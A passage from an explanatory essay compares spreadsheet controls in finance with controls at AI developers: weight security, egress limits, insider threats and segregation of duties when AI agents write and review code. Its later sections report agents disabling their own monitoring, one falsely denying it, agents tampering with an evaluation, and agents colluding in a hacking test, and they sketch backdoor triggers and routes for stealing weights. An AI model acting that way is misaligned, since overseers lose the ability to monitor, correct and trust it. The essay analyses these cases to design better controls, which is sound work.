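How well this works depends on the second person. An approver who gets twenty requests a day, all from trusted colleagues and nearly all legitimate, will probably start approving them without much thought. Anthropic has not published how long access lasts, who may approve it or how often approvers refuse. The refusal rate would be the most useful of these to an outsider.

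Two people who conspire can defeat the control, and so can a hacker who takes over an engineer's computer and waits until the engineer has legitimate access. The control also covers only requests from employees. The servers that answer customers load the weights without approval, so someone who can change the software on those servers may never need to make a request. Anthropic's rules for reviewing code therefore protect the weights too.

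### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its weights. It calls these limits egress bandwidth controls, and regards them as more experimental than the rest of its measures. They rely on the fact that weights are very large. The imaginary trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 million bits a second (100 Mbit/s), copying it out would take:

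16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

The table compares this with a 5-megabyte spreadsheet at three speeds.

| Speed | 2 TB of weights | 5 MB spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 40 seconds |

At the slowest speed, a thief needs half a year to copy the weights but less than a minute to copy the spreadsheet. The size of the weights therefore gives the security team time to notice a theft, a protection spreadsheets never had. This is the clearest case of a control on weights that has no counterpart in the PricewaterhouseCoopers list.

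The 185 days are a best case. A thief could first compress the weights to half a byte each, which would cut the time to 46 days and leave a somewhat worse but still very capable model. The delay also helps only if somebody is monitoring outgoing data, since a speed limit alone would eventually let all the weights out. The developer therefore needs a running total of how much data has left and a record of where it went.

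Legitimate traffic makes this harder. If a service sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, that is 32 Mbit/s of text, and the developer can't set the limit lower without cutting customers off. Someone who controlled the servers and could disguise the weights as 3 percent of that text could send them out at about 1 Mbit/s without exceeding the limit. Checking that answers came from the approved model, as Anthropic's prototype does, would leave a thief less room to hide data in them.

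The developer also has to send its own weights to new data centres at high speed, so those routes need an exemption from the network limit or a separate control. The limit does not stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and carrying them out. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy all 2 terabytes in 67 minutes.

Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and did not publish the speeds. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The work had already been useful because it made the company find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

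### Encryption and access reviews in the EU Code

Besides the registry of copies, Appendix 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice has several measures for the weights of unreleased models. Under the AI Office's text, developers should:

- control access to every device that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and store the keys on a dedicated security chip;
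- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off;
- use confidential computing "as appropriate";
- let only necessary staff into data centres, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices.

A 256-bit key has 2^216 times as many possible values as the 40-bit key that protected a spreadsheet in 2004, so nobody will find it by trial and error. A thief would try to steal the stored key or copy the decrypted weights from the server's memory.

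Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights in memory. The processor keeps a program and its data in a sealed area that the machine's owner and other software cannot read. Before it receives the key to decrypt the weights, the processor sends a signed statement identifying the software it is running, and the developer releases the key only if that software is on its approved list. Companies never needed this for spreadsheets because they normally trusted the people who ran their own servers. A developer that rents chips from another company has much more reason to use confidential computing, although the words "as appropriate" give the developer considerable freedom not to.

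Appendix 4.3 covers the people and programs that use the weights while the model runs. Developers should authorise only those they need, require more than a password to log in, and review the authorisations at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool should review any software that can reach the weights. Developers should also limit how fast that software can send data out, and minimise the number of people who can reach the weights without these protections.

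An auditor from 2005 would have recognized the six-monthly review but might have thought it a little infrequent. An engineer who changes teams in January could keep access they no longer need until July. That is a long time for model weights, so Anthropic's automatic expiry is the better control. The appendix also doesn't limit how many people may have access, so a company could comply with a list of a thousand if it could justify each name.

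### RAND's five security levels

Whether such controls are enough depends on who is trying to get in. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of security levels. Each level describes an attacker, and a company reaches that level if it could probably stop them.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
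| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A capable state's routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

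RAND's team thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. Their advice on access included keeping the weights on a small number of systems, letting fewer people reach them, and hardening the software those people use to do so. The EU Code has much the same measures. Its definition of a non-state outside attacker, ten professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, also closely matches level 3.

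Accountants had no comparable scale. Under Section 404, companies assess whether their controls could miss a material error, and most errors come from honest people. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a thief who finds one route blocked will look for another. A control that stops a lone hacker may therefore do nothing against an intelligence service, so a developer's claim to have "strong" access control means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it can stop.

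Outside estimates, including the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies' security at about level 3, which is not designed to stop attacks by states. The piece also notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on the security of its weights. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard. It expects the task to get harder because it keeps adding computing sites from providers with uneven security.

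The appendix lists ten controls, among them two-party approval, egress limits, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, which doesn't identify the six. There are good reasons not to give attackers a list of gaps, but without the caveats an outsider can't tell whether two-party approval covers every copy of the weights or has a large exception.

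Anthropic used to require itself to strengthen security before building stronger models. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that level 4 is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, arguing that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them. It did not lower its existing protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi approved of the industry recommendation covering insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and the current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

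### What other developers have published

OpenAI described its access controls in unusual detail in June 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the stored weights of its research models, and the approval expired. Its research network blocked traffic to any internet address that was not on an approved list. Anthropic's egress limits restrict how fast data can leave, while OpenAI's list restricted where it could go. Each control partly covers a gap in the other. Egress limits would slow a thief who sends data to an account with an approved storage service, and an approved list would block slow transfers to other addresses that might otherwise go unnoticed.

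Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends security from roughly level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model can do, with the highest level for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for the industry, so they don't show which level Google has reached.

Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Only core research, safety and security teams would have access to the weights of the most capable models. For still more dangerous models, Microsoft expected to need physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, a stricter form of Anthropic's idea.

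Meta's framework of the same month would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. For critical-risk models, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models, but it published little evidence for this.

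These statements are hard to compare because some describe controls, some attackers, and some plans for models that don't exist yet. None of the companies, including Anthropic, appears to have published how many people can access its weights, a number that a finance department could have produced for any of its spreadsheets in an afternoon.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The ASL-3 standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders.

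A "sophisticated" insider is anyone inside the company, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. That includes the engineer with the damaged checkpoint and anyone else who can use the two-party system. Anthropic has a control for these people but doesn't promise that it would stop one who was determined to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's standard, as written, falls short of that level on this point.

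It is also in tension with the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed. Signatories undertake to protect against insider threats, and the AI Office lists senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models as examples. But the attached measures are modest. They include background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, and training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. A company could do both and still be unable to stop a trusted engineer from misusing their access.

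In November 2025 an outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own standard, under which it had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two of those companies also develop competing frontier models. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, that company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines with the weights in memory. The critic thought there was perhaps a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year, but pointed out that the standard made no exception for unlikely attackers.

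Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Anthropic had already written that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. A second employee, who works on the policy, replied that the threat was out of scope because people at the cloud companies could count as insiders.

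The critic objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" that way. That reading might extend the exclusion to two or three thousand people instead of fifty or a hundred. The second employee then said he had meant only people at the partners with authorised access to the weights, and he didn't believe there were thousands of them. He thought the standard did cover people who could merely reach the machines, and that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details.

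This reply is more reasonable than the first, but it doesn't fit the footnote, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not authorised access to the weights themselves. The critic had the stronger argument about what the policy meant. The employee couldn't explain the wording either and offered to push for a clearer version.

The critic and another participant disagreed about whether Anthropic was actually unprotected. The other participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its staff, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gap in that design. Physical access to a server does not by itself let someone read its memory. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the extra protection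 data centres would need. Neither side could settle the point in public because the companies keep the relevant contracts and server designs confidential.

A further objection may matter more in practice. The standard covers organised crime, and criminals usually get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic can't stop an engineer with access from stealing the weights, it may also struggle to stop a criminal using that engineer's computer. Two-party control helps because the criminal still needs a second person's approval, but the exclusion makes it hard to tell how much protection Anthropic is promising.

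### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an access control failure at Anthropic made the news. The company had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic planned to give only about 40 companies access at first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group started using the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

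SiliconANGLE (2026) added that the group had supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The story's source maintained that they had not used the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

Anthropic later gave its own findings on what is very probably the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through a contractor all match. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported in August that contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut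 off their access within 90 minutes.

According to Anthropic, nobody took the model's weights, and press reports don't contradict that, although headlines described the model as leaked. The group could send questions to the model on servers Anthropic controlled, and lost that access when Anthropic cancelled the key. Cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using a copy of the weights. The incident did not test two-party control or egress limits, because the group didn't need to open or move the weights.

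Unauthorised use can still do harm. The group could have used the model to look for flaws in other people's software, or collected its answers to train a distilled model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the distilled model measurably better at risky tasks. A script sending a request every five seconds would collect that many transcripts in about 14 hours. There is no evidence that the group tried.

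Spreadsheet auditors knew this kind of failure well. Somebody outside the intended group had working credentials, and the company found out from a third party instead of from its own checks. The same contractors' platforms had a larger fault of this type. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters for about 50,000 people, whom outside firms had vetted. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the saved conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. A review of access rights every six months would have happened at least once in those eleven months. But the EU Code requires such reviews for access to the weights, and these people had access only to the model's answers.

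Anthropic has since tightened controls on several of the ways to use its models, but it thinks that making powerful models harder to use without safeguards also makes their weights more attractive to steal.

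## Segregation of duties when AI agents make the changes

Independent sign-off and two-party control both rely on segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or system may both make a change and approve it. PricewaterhouseCoopers illustrated the rule in its white paper with an unnamed bank trader whose own computer fed data into the spreadsheet that the bank used to check him. He was almost certainly John Rusnak of Allfirst, because the details match those in the official investigation's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, 2002).

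### A check that ran on the trader's own figures

Allfirst formally separated trading from risk measurement. Rusnak traded currencies, and an employee in risk control calculated his value-at-risk, which was not supposed to exceed $1.55 million. But her spreadsheet took some of its data from Rusnak's computer, including his "holdover" trades, which he had supposedly made late in the day. Rusnak invented these trades, which seemed to cancel out part of his real position, so the spreadsheet showed much less risk than the bank was running.

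Holdovers appeared on 52 of the 58 days the investigators sampled. Sometimes Rusnak left the same one in place for three days. Comparing the holdovers with the next day's recorded trades would have caught him, but nobody made the comparison.

He also supplied the exchange rates that the bank used to value his trades. In 2000 a risk control analyst wanted to replace a manual check of the rates with an automatic feed from Reuters. Rusnak said he needed the rates too, and suggested that the feed run through one of his files. That July a second analyst, from risk assessment, wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." When she asked why the back office didn't get its own rates, she heard that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for the feed.

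Early in 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet. The cells for the yen and the euro, the two currencies he traded most, took their rates from his computer, bypassing Reuters. Allfirst fixed this only in October 2001, fourteen months after her first note, and even then nobody checked whether he had used the opportunity, which he had. The $10,000 feed might not have prevented Allfirst's loss, since the investigators did not blame it on any single weakness, but it would have removed one of his main ways of hiding the loss.

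At Allfirst, one person did the trading and someone in another department did the checking, so a review that looked only at who did each job would have found nothing wrong. The check failed because it relied on data the trader supplied.

### How much of the work AI does

At AI companies, programs now usually make the changes. Claude writes about 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the company's securities filing of October 2026, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Infobae's report on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it.

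Research is also shifting to AI agents, though less of it has shifted. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In February the share was under 1 percent. "Leads" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

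The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. A Chinese news report on that post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them by type. Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of that work was automated.

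So Claude both supplied the evidence for a measurement of itself and graded that evidence. Nothing suggests it got the answer wrong, and reading 15,000 tasks by hand would have been slow. But the arrangement has the same weakness as Allfirst's spreadsheet, and an outsider can't easily make up for it. METR, an independent evaluator with unusually good access, tried to do so in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

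OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

AI also does some of the checking. The Claude reviews that Anthropic described in May 2025 were a modest measure to keep its engineers productive, and included rechecking small updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. But Claude now writes most of the code, so when it reviews a routine change, it is usually reviewing its own work.

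### Whether two instances count as two parties

Suppose one instance of Claude changes a reward rule and a second instance reviews the change. An instance is a separate running copy of the same model, with its own instructions and conversation. The company's software would record that one account wrote the change and another approved it.

The second instance is useful because it hasn't seen the first one's conversation and has to judge what the code does rather than what the author meant it to do. It would very likely have found the invoice row that the analyst forgot to update. It also reads the four-hundredth change of the day as carefully as the first.

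But both instances have the same weights, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose one AI review misses 100 of 1,000 faulty changes. A second reviewer that was just as good but had entirely different weaknesses would miss only 10 of those 100. But if 80 of the 100 are faults that the model never recognises, and it missed the other 20 by chance, a second or third instance will miss the same 80.

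Deliberate attacks make the overlap worse. If someone has planted documents in the training data that make the model misbehave when it reads a certain phrase, every instance has the fault, and one code comment containing that phrase could trigger it in both the author and the reviewer.

Segregation of duties also assumes that the two parties won't conspire, since a colleague who helps with a fraud risks dismissal or prison. Instances of a model have no such reason to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. This was a test of hacking ability, so it's weak evidence about ordinary code review, but it does show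 that agents can coordinate even when they are run separately.

Two agents also count as one party if the same engineer instructs both, even when their weights differ, because the engineer can tell the reviewing agent what to ignore.

A model from another company would be a more independent reviewer, but it is hard to know how much more independent, because developers train on much of the same public text. For now, it seems best to treat a review by a second instance of the same model as a good automatic test, and to require a person's approval wherever the rules call for a second party.

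### What OpenAI's agents changed

OpenAI has disclosed several cases in which agents altered the systems meant to check them. In *AI #195* (November 2026), thezvi quoted OpenAI's account of a 19 July incident in which five agents changed the settings of an evaluation on the company's own research computers and obtained private grading code. This closely resembles what happened at Allfirst, because the agents had access to the evaluation they were undergoing.

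Two cases in October were more ordinary and therefore more useful to anyone designing controls. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was repairing software on 3 October when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setting and removed the program's monitoring to match another version. It then told the user that it had not done so.

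Both agents considered whether they should keep the monitoring, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence (too much determination to finish the task) but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. OpenAI runs many agents and did not say how many tasks went normally, so these cases don't show how common the behaviour is.

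They do show a failure of permissions. A person had approved the repair and nobody had approved the change to the alerts, but the agent's account still allowed it to make that change. Without that permission, the agent could not have changed the alerts, however it read the instruction. A developer can therefore fix the permissions before finding out whether the agent was overzealous or trying to avoid detection.

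The false denial shows why an engineer approving an agent's change should review the list of changed lines, which the version control system generates automatically. An engineer who relies on the agent's own account of what it changed is getting the evidence from the party being checked.

### Dividing the rights

The proposed remedies are mostly ordinary security practices applied to agents. OpenAI is working to make it harder for models to disable monitoring. Anthropic recommends that developers limit AI models' opportunities for sabotage by dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can do in them, and reviewing code.

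Agents first need their own identities. An agent that works through an engineer's account has all of that engineer's rights, and the log records its actions under the engineer's name. With a separate account for each task, the company can see which agent made a change, give it only the rights required for the task, and cancel the account when the task ends.

For a change to a reward rule, a developer might divide the rights like this:

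| | Propose the change | Approve it | Alter the monitoring | Edit the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent that reviews it | No | No, may only comment | No | No |
| Engineer who gave the instructions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second engineer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Security team | No | No | Yes, with two people | No |

The engineer who instructed an agent to make a change can't approve that change. Otherwise one person could both make and approve a change, and the log would show the agent as a second party when it was only a tool. The last column has no exceptions because the log belongs in a store where entries can be added but not edited. Anthropic's planned central activity records would need the same protection.

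Allfirst's experience also suggests that the reviewing agent should run the tests itself, on the code that will go into service. A review that relies on the author's summary or test results adds very little.

Changes to reward rules, data mixtures and live system prompts need a person's approval. So do changes to monitoring, agents' permissions and the reviewing agent's instructions, because someone who controls these can get any other change through.

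AI agents' permissions, however, have been expanding. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and it made Anthropic's developers more productive. The company argued that as agents become more useful, more is lost by not using them, and that the engineering task is to limit how much damage a failure can do.

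### Models and chief executives as insiders

The EU's Code of Practice counts AI models as possible insiders, which gives developers a reason to check what a model can access, as they would with an engineer. But some of the Code's measures against insiders, such as background checks, make sense only for people.

The commitment behind those measures is also narrower than segregation of duties, covering the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. The agent that switched off the alerts stole nothing and arguably had access to everything it used. A company could therefore follow the Code closely and still let an agent approve its own work.

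Anthropic also counts AI systems as insiders in its current policy, and is more explicit about what they might do, saying that they could influence how their successors are trained or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic recommends that the developer consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence, just as an auditor at Allfirst could have considered whether the exchange rates had been manipulated.

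The policy recommends controls on what employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with a company's own models. The controls should ensure that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access gets little help from the models in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. It is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

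Accountants have long worried that managers will override controls, and AS 2201 tells auditors to consider whether a company's controls address that risk. AI agents increase it. A chief executive who wanted to train a hidden loyalty into a model would once have needed the help of many engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell a journalist. With enough capable agents, he might need only the engineers' permissions. Companies never had to write down the protection the engineers provided, because the work itself required so many people.

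A rule is hard to enforce against someone who can fire the enforcer. Rusnak's boss, who ranked far below the chief executive, tried to have the risk assessors redirect all questions about Rusnak's trading to him. The back office thought management favoured the traders because they made the money. Having a second approver for the most sensitive changes report to the board instead of the chief executive would help, but only if the board understood what it was being asked to protect.

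### Whether human reviewers can keep up

The time spent on review limits how much an AI agent can speed up the work. Suppose a change takes an engineer eight hours to write and a colleague two hours to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the total falls from ten hours to two and a half, so the work goes four times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the change instantly, the review would still take two hours, so the work could go at most five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

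If people reviewed only one change in ten, the average would fall to 0.7 hours and the work would go about 14 times as fast. A company racing its competitors will find that very tempting. Allfirst's analyst replaced a manual check with an automatic one for much the same reason.

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A likely reason is the volume of code, which is now 45 times as large, according to the filing. If reading one engineer's daily output took a colleague half an hour in 2024, reading it at the same pace now would take 22.5 hours. Volume is a crude measure, and much of the new code may be simple or repetitive, but even after any plausible adjustment, people could not read all of it carefully.

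Reviewers also have to judge larger pieces of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. A reviewer who sees only the result of such a task has to reconstruct two working days of decisions or take them on trust.

Anthropic's coding tool used to ask users for permission at each step, and Anthropic found that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests, though that rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. Engineers reviewing a reward rule may be more careful than users of a product, but the two-party control on weights still depends on an approver who could become less attentive in the same way.

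Anthropic mostly uses software to monitor its own agents. 凤凰网 reports that in August 2026 one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous or that the system missed some of it. Another system reviews transcripts of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, of which people see roughly the 50 most urgent.

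People can read 50 transcripts a week properly, but software picks them, so reviewers mostly see the kinds of fault that the software already ranks highly. A developer could add 50 transcripts a week, drawn at random from the rest of the flagged ones. If 1 percent of the remaining flagged transcripts contained a serious fault that the software had underrated, the reviewers would have about a 40 percent chance of coming across at least one in any week, and about an 87 percent chance within four weeks.

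## Inspecting the logic and testing the results

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors in a file. PricewaterhouseCoopers's list includes two controls for checking a finished spreadsheet: logic inspection, in which someone other than the author reads the formulas, and overall analytics, which means checking whether the results look right.

The firm thought analytics were not enough on their own, and Panko described two situations in which they would fail. In the first, a company's capital budget contained an error that would have come to several hundred million dollars, but the error was too small a share of the total to look odd. In the second, a company models something new, such as buying a competitor, and even a large error can look normal because nobody knows what the answer should be.

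AI developers can similarly test what a model does, which roughly corresponds to analytics, or study its internal workings to find out why, which roughly corresponds to logic inspection. Nobody can read a model's weights the way an accountant reads a formula, but this difference undermines the comparison with spreadsheets only if reading the formulas was an effective check.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

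Panko collected studies in which checkers inspected real organisations' spreadsheets in detail. They found errors in 94 percent of 88 spreadsheets, and many of the errors were large. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted an error only if it changed a bottom-line figure by at least 5 percent, and still found one in 91 percent of the 23 spreadsheets it checked. In the studies that counted individual cells or formulas, 5.2 percent were wrong on average.

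These spreadsheets were atypical; the largest sample consisted of the 30 most financially significant ones that a consulting firm had audited in a year. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) examined 50 working spreadsheets and found a lower rate of 0.8 to 1.8 percent of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the checkers look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists audits of 367 spreadsheets that together found errors in 24 percent of them, but the later and better audits on the list found errors in at least 86 percent of the spreadsheets they examined.

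Even the lower rates make a wrong total likely, because a total can depend on many formulas. If each of n formulas has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent, a total that depends on 100 separate formulas has a 55 percent chance of including at least one error when 0.8 percent of formulas are wrong, and an 84 percent chance when 1.8 percent are. Some of those errors would be too small to matter, but somebody has to find them to judge their size.

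### Inspecting alone and in threes

Researchers measure how well inspection works by planting errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many of them people find. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors. They then met in groups of three and found 83 percent. The improvement came entirely from pooling individual findings, since no group found an error that all three members had missed. One group left out an error that a member had found.

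Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, got similar results with 42 planted errors, which people had to correct as well as find. They tested 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. They calculated what every possible group of three students would have corrected between them, without having the students meet in groups.

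| Inspectors | Alone | In threes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students (Panko) | 63% | 83% |
| 34 students (Bishop and McDaid) | 58% | 81%, calculated |
| 13 professionals (Bishop and McDaid) | 72% | not calculated |

The professionals did better overall, but not on every error. One formula was supposed to give a warning when spending passed 70,000, but its limit was set to 7,000. A note on the spreadsheet gave the right limit. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58 percent of the students. Bishop and McDaid suspected that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't look at it closely.

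Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reported that participants found an average of 60 percent of errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Powell and two colleagues pointed out in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that most participants in such experiments had no training in finding errors. A trained team at a real company might do better, though it might do worse if the spreadsheet has thousands of formulas and the inspectors get bored.

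If students missed errors purely at random, three who each found 63 percent would together find about 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). The groups of three found 83 percent because some errors are hard for almost everyone to find. Two instances of the same AI model reviewing each other's code have the same problem, and it is probably worse.

Panko criticised PricewaterhouseCoopers for asking for only one inspector, but inspection by a full team takes a lot of time. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five. At that rate, a team of three would have needed 135,000 person-hours to inspect the roughly 900 critical files at Protiviti's energy client, or about 75 years of work for one person.

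Software that flags suspicious cells, a seemingly cheaper alternative to human inspection, did well on planted errors in one study and badly on accidental errors in another. In a 2001 study, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet, and the best tool caught 84 percent of them. Aurigemma and Panko later tested two other tools on 44 student spreadsheets containing 97 accidental errors. Those tools were "almost useless", while people did about as well as they had with planted errors. The two results are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tools, but people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define, which are also the easiest for software to find.

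### What a readable formula is worth

Spreadsheets have limited transparency, since the average inspector misses about two errors in five. Readable formulas help most after somebody has found an error. For example, once a colleague points to the cell in JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet that divides by a sum instead of an average, everyone can agree that it is wrong.

They can usually fix it too, but not always. In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, one formula referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. Of the professionals, 38 percent corrected it, and another 46 percent noticed it but replaced it with a different error.

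Two competent researchers may disagree about what an odd pattern inside a model means, and neither can correct it by typing in a better number, as they could in a spreadsheet. Weights are harder to inspect than formulas, but inspection of weights should be compared with spreadsheet inspection as companies actually do it. One person inspecting a spreadsheet finds about 60 percent of the errors, and most companies in Panko's poll didn't inspect theirs thoroughly.

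### Testing what a model does

A behavioural evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results. It is a more powerful test than checking whether a spreadsheet total looks right, because the developer chooses the questions and can ask millions of them. Programmers test ordinary software in much the same way.

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, thought that testing a spreadsheet by checking its results was unpromising. The tester needs to know the right answer, and for a complicated spreadsheet the only way to get it may be to build another one. AI developers have this problem more with some tasks than with others. A program can check whether a model's code runs, but deciding whether the model's advice to someone in distress was too flattering takes judgement, and developers often use another model for that.

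Panko made an exception for testing after a change. The tester runs the old inputs through the new version and looks for results that should have stayed the same but didn't. Developers can do this with models, but a round of training may slightly change thousands of answers, so they have to decide which differences matter.

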